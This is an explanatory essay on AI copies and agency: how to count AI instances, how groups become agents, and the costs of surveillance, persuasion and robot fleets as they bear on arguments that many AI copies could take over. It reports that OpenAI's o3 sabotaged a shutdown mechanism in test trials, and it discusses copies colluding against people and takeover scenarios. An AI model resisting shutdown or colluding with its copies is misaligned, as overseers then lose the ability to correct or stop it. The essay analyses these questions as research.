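AI researchers face the same problem. ARCHES, a 2020 research agenda by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, distinguishes between handing a task to one AI system and to several, a distinction that requires a rule for counting systems. Counting by location doesn't work, because a single conversation can move between chips in different data centres. The table applies four other possible rules to the seventeen copies.

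| Rule: instances are one agent if they have... | Result for the seventeen copies | Main difficulty |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The same weights | One agent, along with every other instance of the model in the world | It includes strangers' instances and leaves out helpers that run on other models |
| The same memory | Seventeen agents, once their contexts differ | Copies can have part of their memory in common, and one agent's memory changes over time |
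| The same goal | One agent if all of them care only about the overall result | Goals are hard to observe |
| Unified action | One agent while their work fits together | Unity comes in degrees and may not last |

Having the same weights is the easiest of these to check. It is also the rule a developer relies on if it expects a model to accept shutdown because its weights will be kept. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, partly because of the safety risks from models that try to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues point out that the promise will not make models accept shutdown if the agent with the goals is an instance, or a group of instances, rather than the weights.

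Arbel and colleagues find some evidence that models take their copies into account. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would interfere with their own shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy, and that they would never run again if it shut down, resistance increased among the models that had already resisted. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models extend their self-interest to their copies. But the models were told both that they had no other copies and that the shutdown would be permanent, so we can't tell which claim increased their resistance.

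Goals are closer to what matters, but two copies can have goals that are worded the same and still differ. A woman who wants to climb Kilimanjaro does not get what she wants when her friend climbs it. Philosophers call such a goal **indexical** because it refers to whoever holds it. An AI trained to be helpful might have the goal that the user receives help from anyone, in which case the seventeen copies could work together as one agent. Or each copy might have the goal of being the one that helps, which would make them rivals. Their behaviour might not reveal which goal they have, since copies with different goals can behave alike as long as the same actions serve those goals.

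The rule of unified action resembles a view that Arbel and colleagues draw from John Locke, under which mental states belong to the same thinker if they are disposed to interact in the right way. On this view, a team in which one copy's findings change what another does is at least partly one agent. Such an agent could include models from several companies and exclude an identical copy that works for a stranger. The rule of unified action is the most useful of the four for questions about power, because it depends on whether the results of separate work combine. Common goals still matter, because they affect whether the copies would keep working together if someone offered one of them a better deal.

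### How a group can be an agent

If a team of copies acted as one agent, it could do so the way a company or a court does. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organised groups are agents in their own right, with beliefs and aims that they act on. They also show that a group cannot always form consistent beliefs by a majority vote of its members.

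Suppose three copies, each with different documents, must decide whether a city should repair a bridge. They agree that it should do so only if the bridge is unsafe and the city can afford the work.

| | Is the bridge unsafe? | Can the city afford the work? | Should it repair the bridge? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Copy A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy B | Yes | No | No |
| Copy C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

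Each copy is consistent, but the majority is inconsistent because it accepts both reasons for the repair and rejects the repair. To act sensibly, the group needs a procedure. It might vote only on the reasons and then draw the conclusion, but that would commit it to a repair that two of its three members oppose. Identical weights do not prevent the problem, because the copies disagree as a result of what each has read. They could solve it by putting all their documents into one context, if the documents fit.

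Arbel and colleagues propose to give groups of AIs a procedure of this kind through a new type of legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation". People would own it, AIs would run it, and it could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The AIs in charge would have a reason to delegate only to others with the same goals, and to audit them, because a disloyal subordinate could waste the corporation's money and computing power. Corporations whose AIs chose badly would tend to fail, so the survivors should behave more like single agents. Under this proposal, AIs would have to build unity and check it, even among copies. They would also need to recognise each other's goals well enough for the scheme to work, although Arbel and colleagues list the difficulty of observing goals as one of the main obstacles to counting agents.

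### Dangerous groups that are not one mind

Proponents of the argument from numbers can accept that the copies are a population rather than one agent. Armies have conquered countries without being a single agent, and Karnofsky's argument requires only that enough of the AIs cooperate for long enough. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* considers several reasons to doubt that they would, including how badly humans predict each other's behaviour even after evolving together for hundreds of thousands of years. It still argues that there is a decent chance that AIs with bad goals would work together against people, partly because developers would have trained them to work in teams.

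Some dangers can arise without any agreement among AIs. In the story of the home network, the group could commit a crime without any system intending one. According to the 2036 analysis, Critch has described how companies, governments and AIs could together form a harmful process that does not depend on any particular agent. Copies add a further risk because they are likely to have the same flaws. A fraudulent message that deceives one instance of a model might deceive a million at once, even if they never communicate.

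Uncoordinated harm is still different from a takeover. A million copies that merely make the same mistake cannot carry out a secret plan over several years or change it together when people resist. Karnofsky's scenario is less likely if the copies are a divided population, but that division does not protect against accidents, shared faults or one well-organised group among them.

### Where the views part

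The disagreement depends on four questions, and a person could answer yes to some and no to others. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, could accept that an AI might run a huge number of capable copies and still expect institutions to limit what those copies could do.

1. **How many streams and bodies can one AI run?** The estimates of millions of copies count the computation needed for work at a computer. Following video from thousands of cameras may need more, and a robot also needs motors, electricity and repairs.
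2. **Do extra copies add ability?** Both sides can agree that a thousand copies will search a thousand archives faster than one. They disagree about how much valuable work divides up in this way, and about how often copies would repeat each other's ideas and errors.
3. **Do the copies act together?** Identical weights might help copies to predict and trust each other, while separate users, contexts and instructions would pull them apart. Their behaviour when cooperation is costly is more informative than how similar they are.
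4. **Does ability turn into power?** Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and the Carnegie Endowment's summary of an interview with Kapoor gives his view that even capable systems need human and institutional choices to wield power in the world. Karnofsky thinks that a large enough population of AIs could overcome human resistance. The 2036 analysis suggests a third possibility, in which governments give a much smaller number of AIs weapons, protected sites and authority because they are afraid of falling behind their rivals.

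## Following many conversations and video feeds at once

Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). If 500 million people each used a chatbot for one hour a week, about 3 million conversations would be open at any one time, on average. One copy of a model's weights can produce replies for many people in the same pass, so a provider doesn't need a separate set of hardware for each conversation.

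### Why extra conversations are cheap

To produce a token, a chip reads the model's weights from its memory and does arithmetic with them. Reading is the slow part. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates that Nvidia's H100 AI chip can do about 295 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A model that stores each weight in two bytes needs only about one operation per byte to produce a token for one user, so the chip's arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

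Batching uses this idle capacity by letting the chip apply each weight it reads to hundreds of requests before it reads the next one. Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, takes up 140 GB, so it needs at least two H100s, which have 80 GB each. Two H100s need about 21 milliseconds to read all the weights. In that time they could produce one token each for almost 300 users instead of just one, if they had nothing else to read. Beyond that number, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) explains that a larger batch then makes every user wait longer for each token and saves the provider nothing.

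A model has to write its reply one token at a time, but it can process the tokens of a document or video clip together, so the chip uses each weight many times for a single request. According to *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, an input of more than about 240 tokens is enough to keep one of Google's AI chips fully busy. Batching therefore saves a lot of chip time when a model writes to a thousand people, but little when a thousand cameras each send it a stream of images. The chip time needed to watch the cameras rises roughly in proportion to their number.

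### Memory for each context

Each conversation also needs some memory of its own. For every token in the context, the model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to process the token again each time it adds a word to its reply. Engineers call this store the key-value cache. In a common design, its size is:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

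The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. Layers are the successive stages of the model's calculation. Key-value heads are parallel parts of a layer, each storing its own list of numbers about the token, and the head dimension is the length of that list.

Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. If each number takes 2 bytes, one token needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. This is tens of thousands of times more than the few letters of text it represents. A server with 500 GB of free memory would hold about 15 contexts of 100,000 tokens, each the length of a novel, or about 1,500 contexts of 1,000 tokens. MinIO's *KV Cache Sizing*, a guide from a data storage company, describes a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips that has about twice that much memory free, roughly 990 GB, after loading a model of this size. When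 the contexts outgrow the memory, the provider has to move some to slower storage or process them again when they are next needed.

These contexts take up memory and also take time to read. The chip reads the weights once for the whole batch, but it has to read each user's context separately. How To Scale Your Model works through an example with an older model, LLaMA 2-13B, running on eight of Google's chips with 8,192 tokens of context per request. The table gives the theoretical maximum speeds for the model as it is and for a version that needs a fifth of the memory per token.

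| Requests in one pass | Tokens per second, all requests | Tokens per second, each request | All requests, with a fifth of the memory | Each request, with a fifth of the memory |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 201 | 201 | 240 | 240 |
| 16 | 788 | 49 | 2,212 | 138 |
| 64 | 923 | 14 | 3,757 | 59 |
| 240 | 964 | 4 | 4,529 | 19 |

The original model produces only about four times as many tokens when it handles 16 requests at once as when it handles one, and 16 requests already fill the chips' memory. More memory would help little, since 240 requests would produce only 22% more tokens than 16. With smaller contexts, the same chips can hold 64 requests and produce almost five times as many tokens as the original model does with 16.

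Developers have since reduced this memory much further. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) puts the requirement at 70 KB per token for that model, compared with 516 KB for Meta's LLaMA-3.1 405B. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes a model that needs only 890 bytes per token. The model reuses stored results across several layers, compresses them, and keeps the numbers at very low precision. The 500 GB in the illustration would then hold about 5,600 contexts of 100,000 tokens instead of 15, or slightly fewer, because each context also needs a fixed amount of memory for its most recent tokens. DeepSeek reports that the low precision caused only a marginal loss of performance.

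If thousands of copies work on a common project and begin with the same instructions, the provider can also store the results of processing those instructions once and use them for every copy on the same hardware. Singh lists this among the methods that save memory without changing the model's output.

Another method, dropping old tokens, does change the output. A system can keep the first few tokens and the latest ones and discard the rest, which lets it follow a stream of millions of tokens in a fixed amount of memory, but it can no longer answer questions about what it discarded. Singh warns that when a task depends on details from anywhere in the context, performance can fall suddenly once the system has dropped too much. An instance that watches a door this way could run for months, but it would have no record of who came through last Tuesday unless it had saved a note elsewhere.

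### The price of a million cameras

The number of tokens a commercial model uses for video gives a rough idea of how much computing it would take to watch many places at once. Google's *Media resolution*, a guide for programmers, says that its current Gemini models use 70 tokens for a video frame by default and 280 at high resolution. It recommends the default for recognising actions and the higher setting for small details or dense text. A million cameras that each send one frame a second would produce about 6 trillion tokens a day at the default setting. That is about a third of Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's daily output in 2025, although generating a token takes more hardware time than reading one.

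The table uses the prices Google listed in August 2026 for input to two of its models. Flash-Lite is the cheaper and weaker of the two. Batch mode is a half-price service for work that can wait.

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Cost per day, 70 tokens a frame | Cost per day, 280 tokens a frame |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, batch mode | $0.15 | $0.9 million | $3.6 million |
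| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $1.8 million | $7.3 million |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | $1.50 | $9.1 million | $36.3 million |

At $1.8 million a day for a million cameras, each camera would cost about $660 a year. A large state could afford a million cameras, and a small company a thousand. Google also sells a model for live video at $0.002 a minute, or $2.9 million a day for a million cameras. Sound is cheaper than video because Gemini uses only 25 tokens for each second of audio. Flash-Lite could process a million continuous recordings for about $650,000 a day.

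These figures leave out several costs. The operator would have to install the cameras or gain access to other people's, and send the images to a data centre. The model's output is charged separately, at $2.50 per million tokens for Flash-Lite. If the model wrote a 50-token note about each camera once a minute, this would add only $180,000 a day, but a note about every frame would add $10.8 million. One frame a second is too slow to capture split-second events reliably, and much too slow to control a moving robot.

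Prices may fall quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite studies that found the price of reaching a fixed score on AI tests has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year since 2023. The price per token doesn't always fall, however. Google charges $0.30 per million tokens of video for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and $0.25 for the older 3.1 version, so an operator who always used the newest model would have paid more. Even so, the price of processing video is unlikely to keep a rich government from watching a million cameras.

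### Getting a fact from one feed to another

A fact in one feed matters only if it reaches the instance that needs it. The feeds don't all fit in one context, which would be the simplest place to combine them. At 70 tokens a frame, a context of 1 million tokens holds about four hours of video from one camera, or a single frame from each of about 14,000 cameras. One frame from every camera in the example would fill 70 such contexts. The operator therefore has to reduce the material before an instance can combine it.

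**Filtering** means passing on only the footage that looks relevant. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported in September 2026 that Google had added a mode in which Gemini chooses which parts of a video to load, which cuts the number of tokens by up to 88%. The model can also re-examine a few seconds of footage at a higher frame rate. Filtering works well when someone already has a question about the video, but less well when an event's importance becomes clear only later. The van that appears outside two buildings a week apart looks like any other parked van on the first day, so a filter that looks for break-ins would discard it. The operator could keep all the original footage, but something would still have to prompt a search of last week's recordings.

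**Summaries** keep a little about everything. Suppose instances write a 50-token note about each of a million cameras every minute. Those notes would total 50 million tokens, so other instances would have to condense them to fit into one million-token context. That would leave an average of one token per camera for each minute, which is too short even for "nothing unusual", so most cameras would have to go unmentioned.

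With a **shared database**, no single instance has to hold everything in its context. Each instance could record the number plate of every vehicle along with the place and time, and any other instance could look up a plate later. This works very well for facts that have an exact label, but less well for a van whose plate is covered in mud or a person who has changed coats. A system might have to compare feeds directly to find a resemblance that has no label, and a million feeds form about 500 billion pairs. A database entry also loses the evidence behind it, so if one instance misreads a plate, every instance that consults the record will repeat the error unless it goes back to the image.

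A database also returns nothing until someone queries it, so the instance watching the second building would need a reason to look up the van. Programmers could avoid this by making the system search automatically for every vehicle and send an alert whenever one appears near two sensitive buildings, but most of those alerts would be about delivery drivers.

### False alarms

The delivery drivers illustrate a general problem with searching for something rare. Suppose a government is looking for 100 people in a population of 100 million, and its system wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The system would flag about a million innocent people, so even if it also flagged all 100 targets, only about one in 10,000 flagged people would be a target. More cameras or more instances would not improve this proportion, because they would add false alarms as quickly as real ones.

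Someone has to check the alarms, and at five minutes each, a million would take a person more than 80,000 hours. Many AI instances could help a lot here. Reading another 10,000 tokens about each of a million people would cost about $15,000 with Gemini 3.6 Flash. If this second check wrongly flagged 1% of the innocent people it examined, it would leave 10,000 of them flagged, and a third check of the same quality would leave 100.

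However, this calculation assumes that the checks make independent mistakes, and copies of one model often make the same ones. If half of the false alarms came from a mistake that every copy makes, about 500,000 would remain no matter how many copies checked them. A different kind of evidence, such as travel records, would help more than another copy looking at the same picture. Each check would also miss some real targets. If each of the three stages recognised 90% of the real targets it checked, the government would find only about 73 of the 100.

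### Face recognition in London

Police in London already use live facial recognition, an AI system that compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the system led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the police scanned more than 3 million faces and put the rate of false alerts at 0.0003%, or about 10 in total.

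This is more than 3,000 times better than the 1% in the example above. At this rate, one scan of 100 million people would produce about 300 false alerts, and if it also found all 100 targets, a quarter of the alerts would be right. But if the government scanned everyone every day, it would get about 300 false alerts each day. The rate might also be worse with a longer watchlist, because each face would have more chances to resemble someone on it.

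SW Londoner, a local news site, reports that the share of the system's alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The police quote a much lower percentage because they count false alerts as a share of all faces scanned.

A low error rate doesn't show whether the searches are fair or useful. About eight in ten of the false alerts were for black people, though the police said the sample was too small for this to be statistically significant. Big Brother Watch (2025), a group that campaigns against mass surveillance, objected that most of the people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest, so even a correct match may not identify a serious criminal. London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) describes a Green politician's criticism that the police were expanding the system without clear legal authority. Human checks are also imperfect.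 SW Londoner reports that the system misidentified a man named Thompson. Officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents.

The London system has a much easier task than the AI in the million-camera example. It has photographs of the people it is looking for and only has to decide whether two faces match. A government that wanted to find people planning a crime would have no such photographs. A general-purpose model could look for suspicious behaviour instead, but many innocent people also behave suspiciously, so the false-alarm rate would probably be much closer to 1% than to London's figure. The London results therefore show that AI can search many faces for known individuals, but not that it can understand what is happening across a city.

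### Persuading people one at a time

A large number of separate instances is better suited to persuasion than to surveillance, because an instance trying to change one person's mind doesn't need to know what is happening in any other conversation. How much power this gives an AI depends partly on how persuasive each instance is.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a political position, such as one about British government policy. They then had a text conversation with a persuader, who was either a human or an AI, and rated the position again. Nobody told them which it was. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic, and the researchers measured each persuader's effect against that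 group.

The human persuaders included ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000 to every group except the ordinary people. They also paid the debaters to study the issues and let them choose which positions to argue. Some of the debaters later returned for about eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

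| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | The AI's lead over them, in points |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The slower AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed people's minds more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

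A phone call might therefore remove much of the advantage, since saying 294 words aloud takes about two minutes. The researchers didn't test speech.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more. The fundraisers' company had raised money for the charity for seven years.

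Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

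Running many instances matters here because skilled persuaders are scarce and expensive. A million conversations of 14 minutes would take about 130 people a year of full-time work, and few organisations could find 130 world-class debaters. An AI could hold all million conversations in one evening if the provider had enough hardware. At Google's August 2026 prices for Gemini 3.1 Pro, each conversation would cost roughly 5 cents, or $50,000 for a million, not counting any reasoning the model did before answering.

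### What conversation adds to broadcasting

Political campaigns can already reach millions of people with a television advertisement or a mass email, but an advertisement gives everyone the same message and can't answer objections. In a conversation, the AI can ask what worries someone about a policy and respond to that. It could also tell landlords one thing and tenants another, and opponents would find it hard to notice the contradiction because each person sees only their own conversation.

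The experiments support part of this case. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. But the experiments compared conversations only with other conversations, not with watching an advertisement or reading the same claims in a leaflet, so they don't measure how much of the effect came from the conversation itself.

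Reaching people is probably harder than persuading them. The participants were paid, and most voters would not spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that how many people see a message often matters more than how persuasive it is, and that platforms' identity checks could keep an AI from contacting its targets. If a campaign still got one voter in ten to have such a conversation, and each had the same effect as in the experiments, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 1.3 points that day, but only 0.2 points of that shift would remain several months later. The campaign could time its conversations for the last week before an election, or repeat them. But its opponents could also use AI, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would add to the effect or merely annoy people.

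Some of these obstacles are smaller for an AI that people already talk to. Hundreds of millions of people open a chatbot every week without being paid to, and some of them ask it about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public. The researchers did not test whether people would respond the same way to an assistant that they use every day and might trust more than a stranger. They also did not test decisions with higher stakes than a £1 donation, such as how to vote.

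The instances in these experiments also worked separately. Each followed the instructions it was given, and none learned from another's successes. A campaign could record which arguments worked on which people and give that information to every instance before its next conversation. This would be much closer to one AI talking to a whole population, and it would need only a modest database. It is unknown whether it would persuade people any better.

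## Operating many robot bodies at once

An AI that operated many robots would need enough hardware to compute their commands, and those commands would have to reach each robot quickly. An extra second does no harm when a chatbot is answering a question, but a robot carrying a glass across a kitchen may drop it or fall over in that time. The AI would also need the robots themselves, which can't be copied the way a developer copies model weights.

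### Fast reactions and slow plans

Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, meets the need for speed by dividing control between neural networks. Its *Introducing Helix 02* describes three that run on one robot at different rates. The slowest interprets the scene and chooses the next step, such as walking to the dishwasher and opening it. A faster one combines that step with data from the cameras, fingertips and joints to set a target position for every joint 200 times a second. The fastest controls balance and contact, and sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second. These jobs constantly affect each other, because lifting a bowl shifts the robot's weight and taking a step changes what it can reach.

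A distant data centre can't easily do the fastest of these jobs. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond. If the data centre is 1,000 km away, a signal takes 10 milliseconds to get there and back, before any computation. The balance network would send ten commands in that time. The table shows how far away a computer could be and still reply before the next update, if the signal's journey were the only delay. The planning rate comes from Figure's *Helix*, which describes the company's 2025 system.

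| Job | Updates per second | Time between updates | Greatest distance to the computer |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Balance and contact | 1,000 | 1 millisecond | 100 km |
| Joint positions | 200 | 5 milliseconds | 500 km |
| Planning | 7 to 9 | 111 to 143 milliseconds | 11,000 to 14,000 km |

In practice the distances are much shorter, because radio links, network equipment and the computation itself also take time. But a controller can often cope with a short delay if the delay is steady. A standing robot tips over roughly like an upside-down pendulum:

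lean after a delay = initial lean × e^(delay ÷ T), where T = √(height of the centre of mass ÷ gravitational acceleration)

If the robot's centre of mass is a metre above the ground, T is about 0.32 seconds. The lean grows by only 3% in 10 milliseconds, which a controller can correct. It grows more than twentyfold in one second, so a robot that was a centimetre off balance would probably fall. A wireless connection that sometimes drops out for a second is therefore a bigger problem than a steady 10-millisecond delay. Grip needs similarly fast correction, since a glass that slips from a robot's hand falls 5 cm in a tenth of a second.

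Designers therefore usually run the software for balance, grip and emergency stops on the robot itself. They have more choice about where to run planning, because the robot often needs a new instruction only every few seconds, and sending one takes very little data.

### One set of weights in several robots

In a 2025 demonstration, Figure ran the same Helix weights on two robots that put away groceries together. Each robot ran its own 7-billion-weight planner and 80-million-weight movement network on two low-power chips. One robot was instructed to hand a bag of cookies to the robot on its right, and the other to take the bag and put it in a drawer. They were two cooperating instances, each using its own cameras, rather than one AI using both robots' cameras.

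Google's system makes a shared planner easier to build. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* presents a model that turns images and language into movement, a separate planning model, and a lighter movement model that runs on the robot. Programmers can access the planner over the internet. Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the planner follows live video, hands each step to whatever software moves a particular robot, and can work on the next step while the robot carries out the current one. Google used it to direct Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, and to divide a task between two very different robots, Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 and Franka's F3 Duo.

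The planner's timing suits this role. In a test that asked for the exact moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, its answers were off by an average of 0.96 seconds. That may be accurate enough for moving on to the next job, but it is too inaccurate for keeping a robot balanced.

A remote planner that directs a hundred robots would be one AI with many bodies in a limited sense. It could decide which robot carries which box, while each robot's own controller kept it upright without the planner's input. The planner also couldn't process all the robots' camera footage for long. At one frame per second and 70 tokens per frame, the footage would fill a 1-million-token context in under two and a half minutes. The planner would have to rely mainly on short reports, like the lead agent in an orchestrated team.

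Copied weights are useful only if the skill works in places where the developer hasn't trained the robot. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure's earlier Helix 02 depended on data from the places where the robot would work. The company tested its successor, Helix 2.5, on tidying, towel folding and bed making in 30 unfamiliar homes, using the same weights for a given task in every home. The robot completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for an otherwise identical system not pretrained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour. Any human intervention for safety counted as a failure.

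This is good evidence that a developer can copy a physical skill into many bodies, though Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results are the company's own and have not been independently peer reviewed. The skill is still unreliable. If each task succeeded 56% of the time independently of the others, a robot would complete three in a row only about 18% of the time, and a million robots with the same skill would leave many tasks unfinished.

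### Cars, warehouses and drones

Larger fleets divide the work in similar ways. The table gives typical arrangements, though details vary between operators.

| System | Central | On board | If the link fails |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Figure's two robots | Nothing needed for movement | Planning and movement | Each can continue with its last instruction |
| Robots with Google's online planner | Planning | Movement | Each can finish its current step, then needs a local planner or has to stop |
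| Driverless taxis | Bookings, map updates, human advice | Driving | The car drives on or stops somewhere safe |
| Warehouse robots | Jobs and routes | Motors, obstacle detection | The robot stops |
| Drone light show | Flight paths, start and abort signals | Stabilisation, following the path | The drone finishes its path, returns or lands |
| Autonomous drone swarm | The overall goal | Flight, route planning, avoiding collisions | Each drone continues alone or returns |

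Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, employs people who respond to requests for help from cars in confusing situations. These helpers can suggest a way round a blocked lane, for example, but the car's software still does the driving. In February 2026, Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey that about 70 helpers were on duty at any one time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

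That ratio works only when the cars need help at different times. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm first, and so many requests came in at once that some cars had to wait, which added to the traffic jams. Suppose each request takes a helper 30 seconds. If 3,000 cars each send one an hour, 25 helpers can keep up, but if each car sends one every five minutes, the company needs 300 helpers. Copies of the same software are likely to need help in the same situations, so these surges may be hard to avoid. An AI doing the helpers' job could start more instances within minutes if it had spare hardware, which would remove this bottleneck.

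Warehouses have far larger fleets because their operators control the surroundings. In mid-2025 Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot, in a network of more than 300 buildings, and introduced DeepFleet, an AI model that manages the robots' traffic. The company expected DeepFleet to cut the robots' travel time by 10%. That is a useful improvement but hardly a new kind of power, and central control helps only because the robots get in each other's way. The fleet is close to the science-fiction picture in size, but most of the coordination takes place within a building, which has about 3,300 robots on average. Routing robots in one warehouse doesn't require tracking those in another.

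In a 2024 light show in Shenzhen, one computer had more than 10,000 drones in the air at once. People had designed the display in advance, and each drone mainly had to stay on its path. A swarm that has to react to its surroundings is much harder to build. In 2022, Xin Zhou and colleagues at Zhejiang University flew ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest without a central pilot. Each drone planned its own route with an on-board computer and broadcast it to the others so that they could avoid collisions.

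In war, an enemy will also try to break the link. A radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so if a drone is 10 km from its operator and 1 km from a jammer of equal power, the jammer's signal is 100 times stronger at the drone than the operator's. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency can help. Russian and Ukrainian forces have also flown drones on long optical cables, which radio jamming can't affect but which limit where the drones can fly. They have also used on-board software to guide drones through the last part of an attack. This software lets a drone continue without the link, but a drone that is cut off can't receive new orders or tell the others what it has found, so jamming can turn a coordinated swarm into a set of isolated instances.

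### How many bodies exist

Five million industrial robots were operating worldwide in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, and the federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Most of these machines are arms that stay in one place. The federation separately counted almost 250,000 service robots shipped for professional use in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

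Humanoids are much rarer, and nobody knows exactly how many there are. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists three estimates of shipments in the first half of 2026: 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. Counterpoint's total passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (Vedomosti, 2026).

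Few of these humanoids do ordinary work. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of the year were for entertainment, research or collecting training data, while 13% were for manufacturing and 5% for warehouses and logistics. The last two groups would total about 4,000 robots. Carmakers testing humanoids usually have fewer than ten, according to Taralej's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*.

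The number of possible AI instances is far larger than the number of humanoid robots being built. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 2025 hardware could run 7 million digital workers, more than 180 times the number of humanoids that makers shipped in the first nine months of 2026. IDC, a market research firm, forecasts 750,000 humanoid shipments in 2030, according to Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı*. At that rate, makers would need more than nine years to build 7 million humanoids, and more than 400 years to build one for each of Karnofsky's 320 million copies.

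If humanoid production doubled every year after 2030, the total would pass 320 million in 2038, but factories would have to make 192 million that year, about twice the number of motor vehicles the world makes now. The International Federation of Robotics, however, expects no mass adoption of general-purpose humanoids in factories or homes in the near or medium term.

Better software could help design robots and run their factories, and robots could do some of the work of building more robots. Building the factories and obtaining the parts would still take time. Taralej reports that Elon Musk said almost all the components of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid, are new and have no supply chain. AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker, told Global Times that prototyping, mass production, delivery and long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges" (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid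 revenue growth*).

Money seems a smaller obstacle. Yeniçağ reports that the average price of a humanoid robot has fallen from $37,000 to $29,600. A million would cost about $30 billion if makers could supply them at that price, and several governments and companies could afford this.

### Electricity, repairs and radio

A robot also costs more to run than an instance. If a humanoid uses 500 watts, a million of them need 500 megawatts, about half the output of a large nuclear reactor. A rich country could supply that, but the robots also have to stop to recharge. A robot that works for five hours and then charges for one is out of use a sixth of the time, unless it can swap batteries.

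Repairs would probably take more organisation. Suppose each of a million robots works 20 hours a day and breaks down once every 1,000 hours. That makes 20,000 breakdowns a day, and if each takes four hours to fix, the fleet would need 10,000 technicians working eight hours a day. Robots might eventually do these repairs, but they would need spare parts, and the robots making repairs would be unavailable for other work.

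Real sites also need preparation. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* describes a ten-month trial at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where Figure's earlier robot, Figure 02, moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 working hours. That rate, roughly one part every 50 seconds, is impressive for a new machine. But the robot worked for only about a sixth of the ten months, and BMW had to add safety barriers and improve the factory's 5G coverage.

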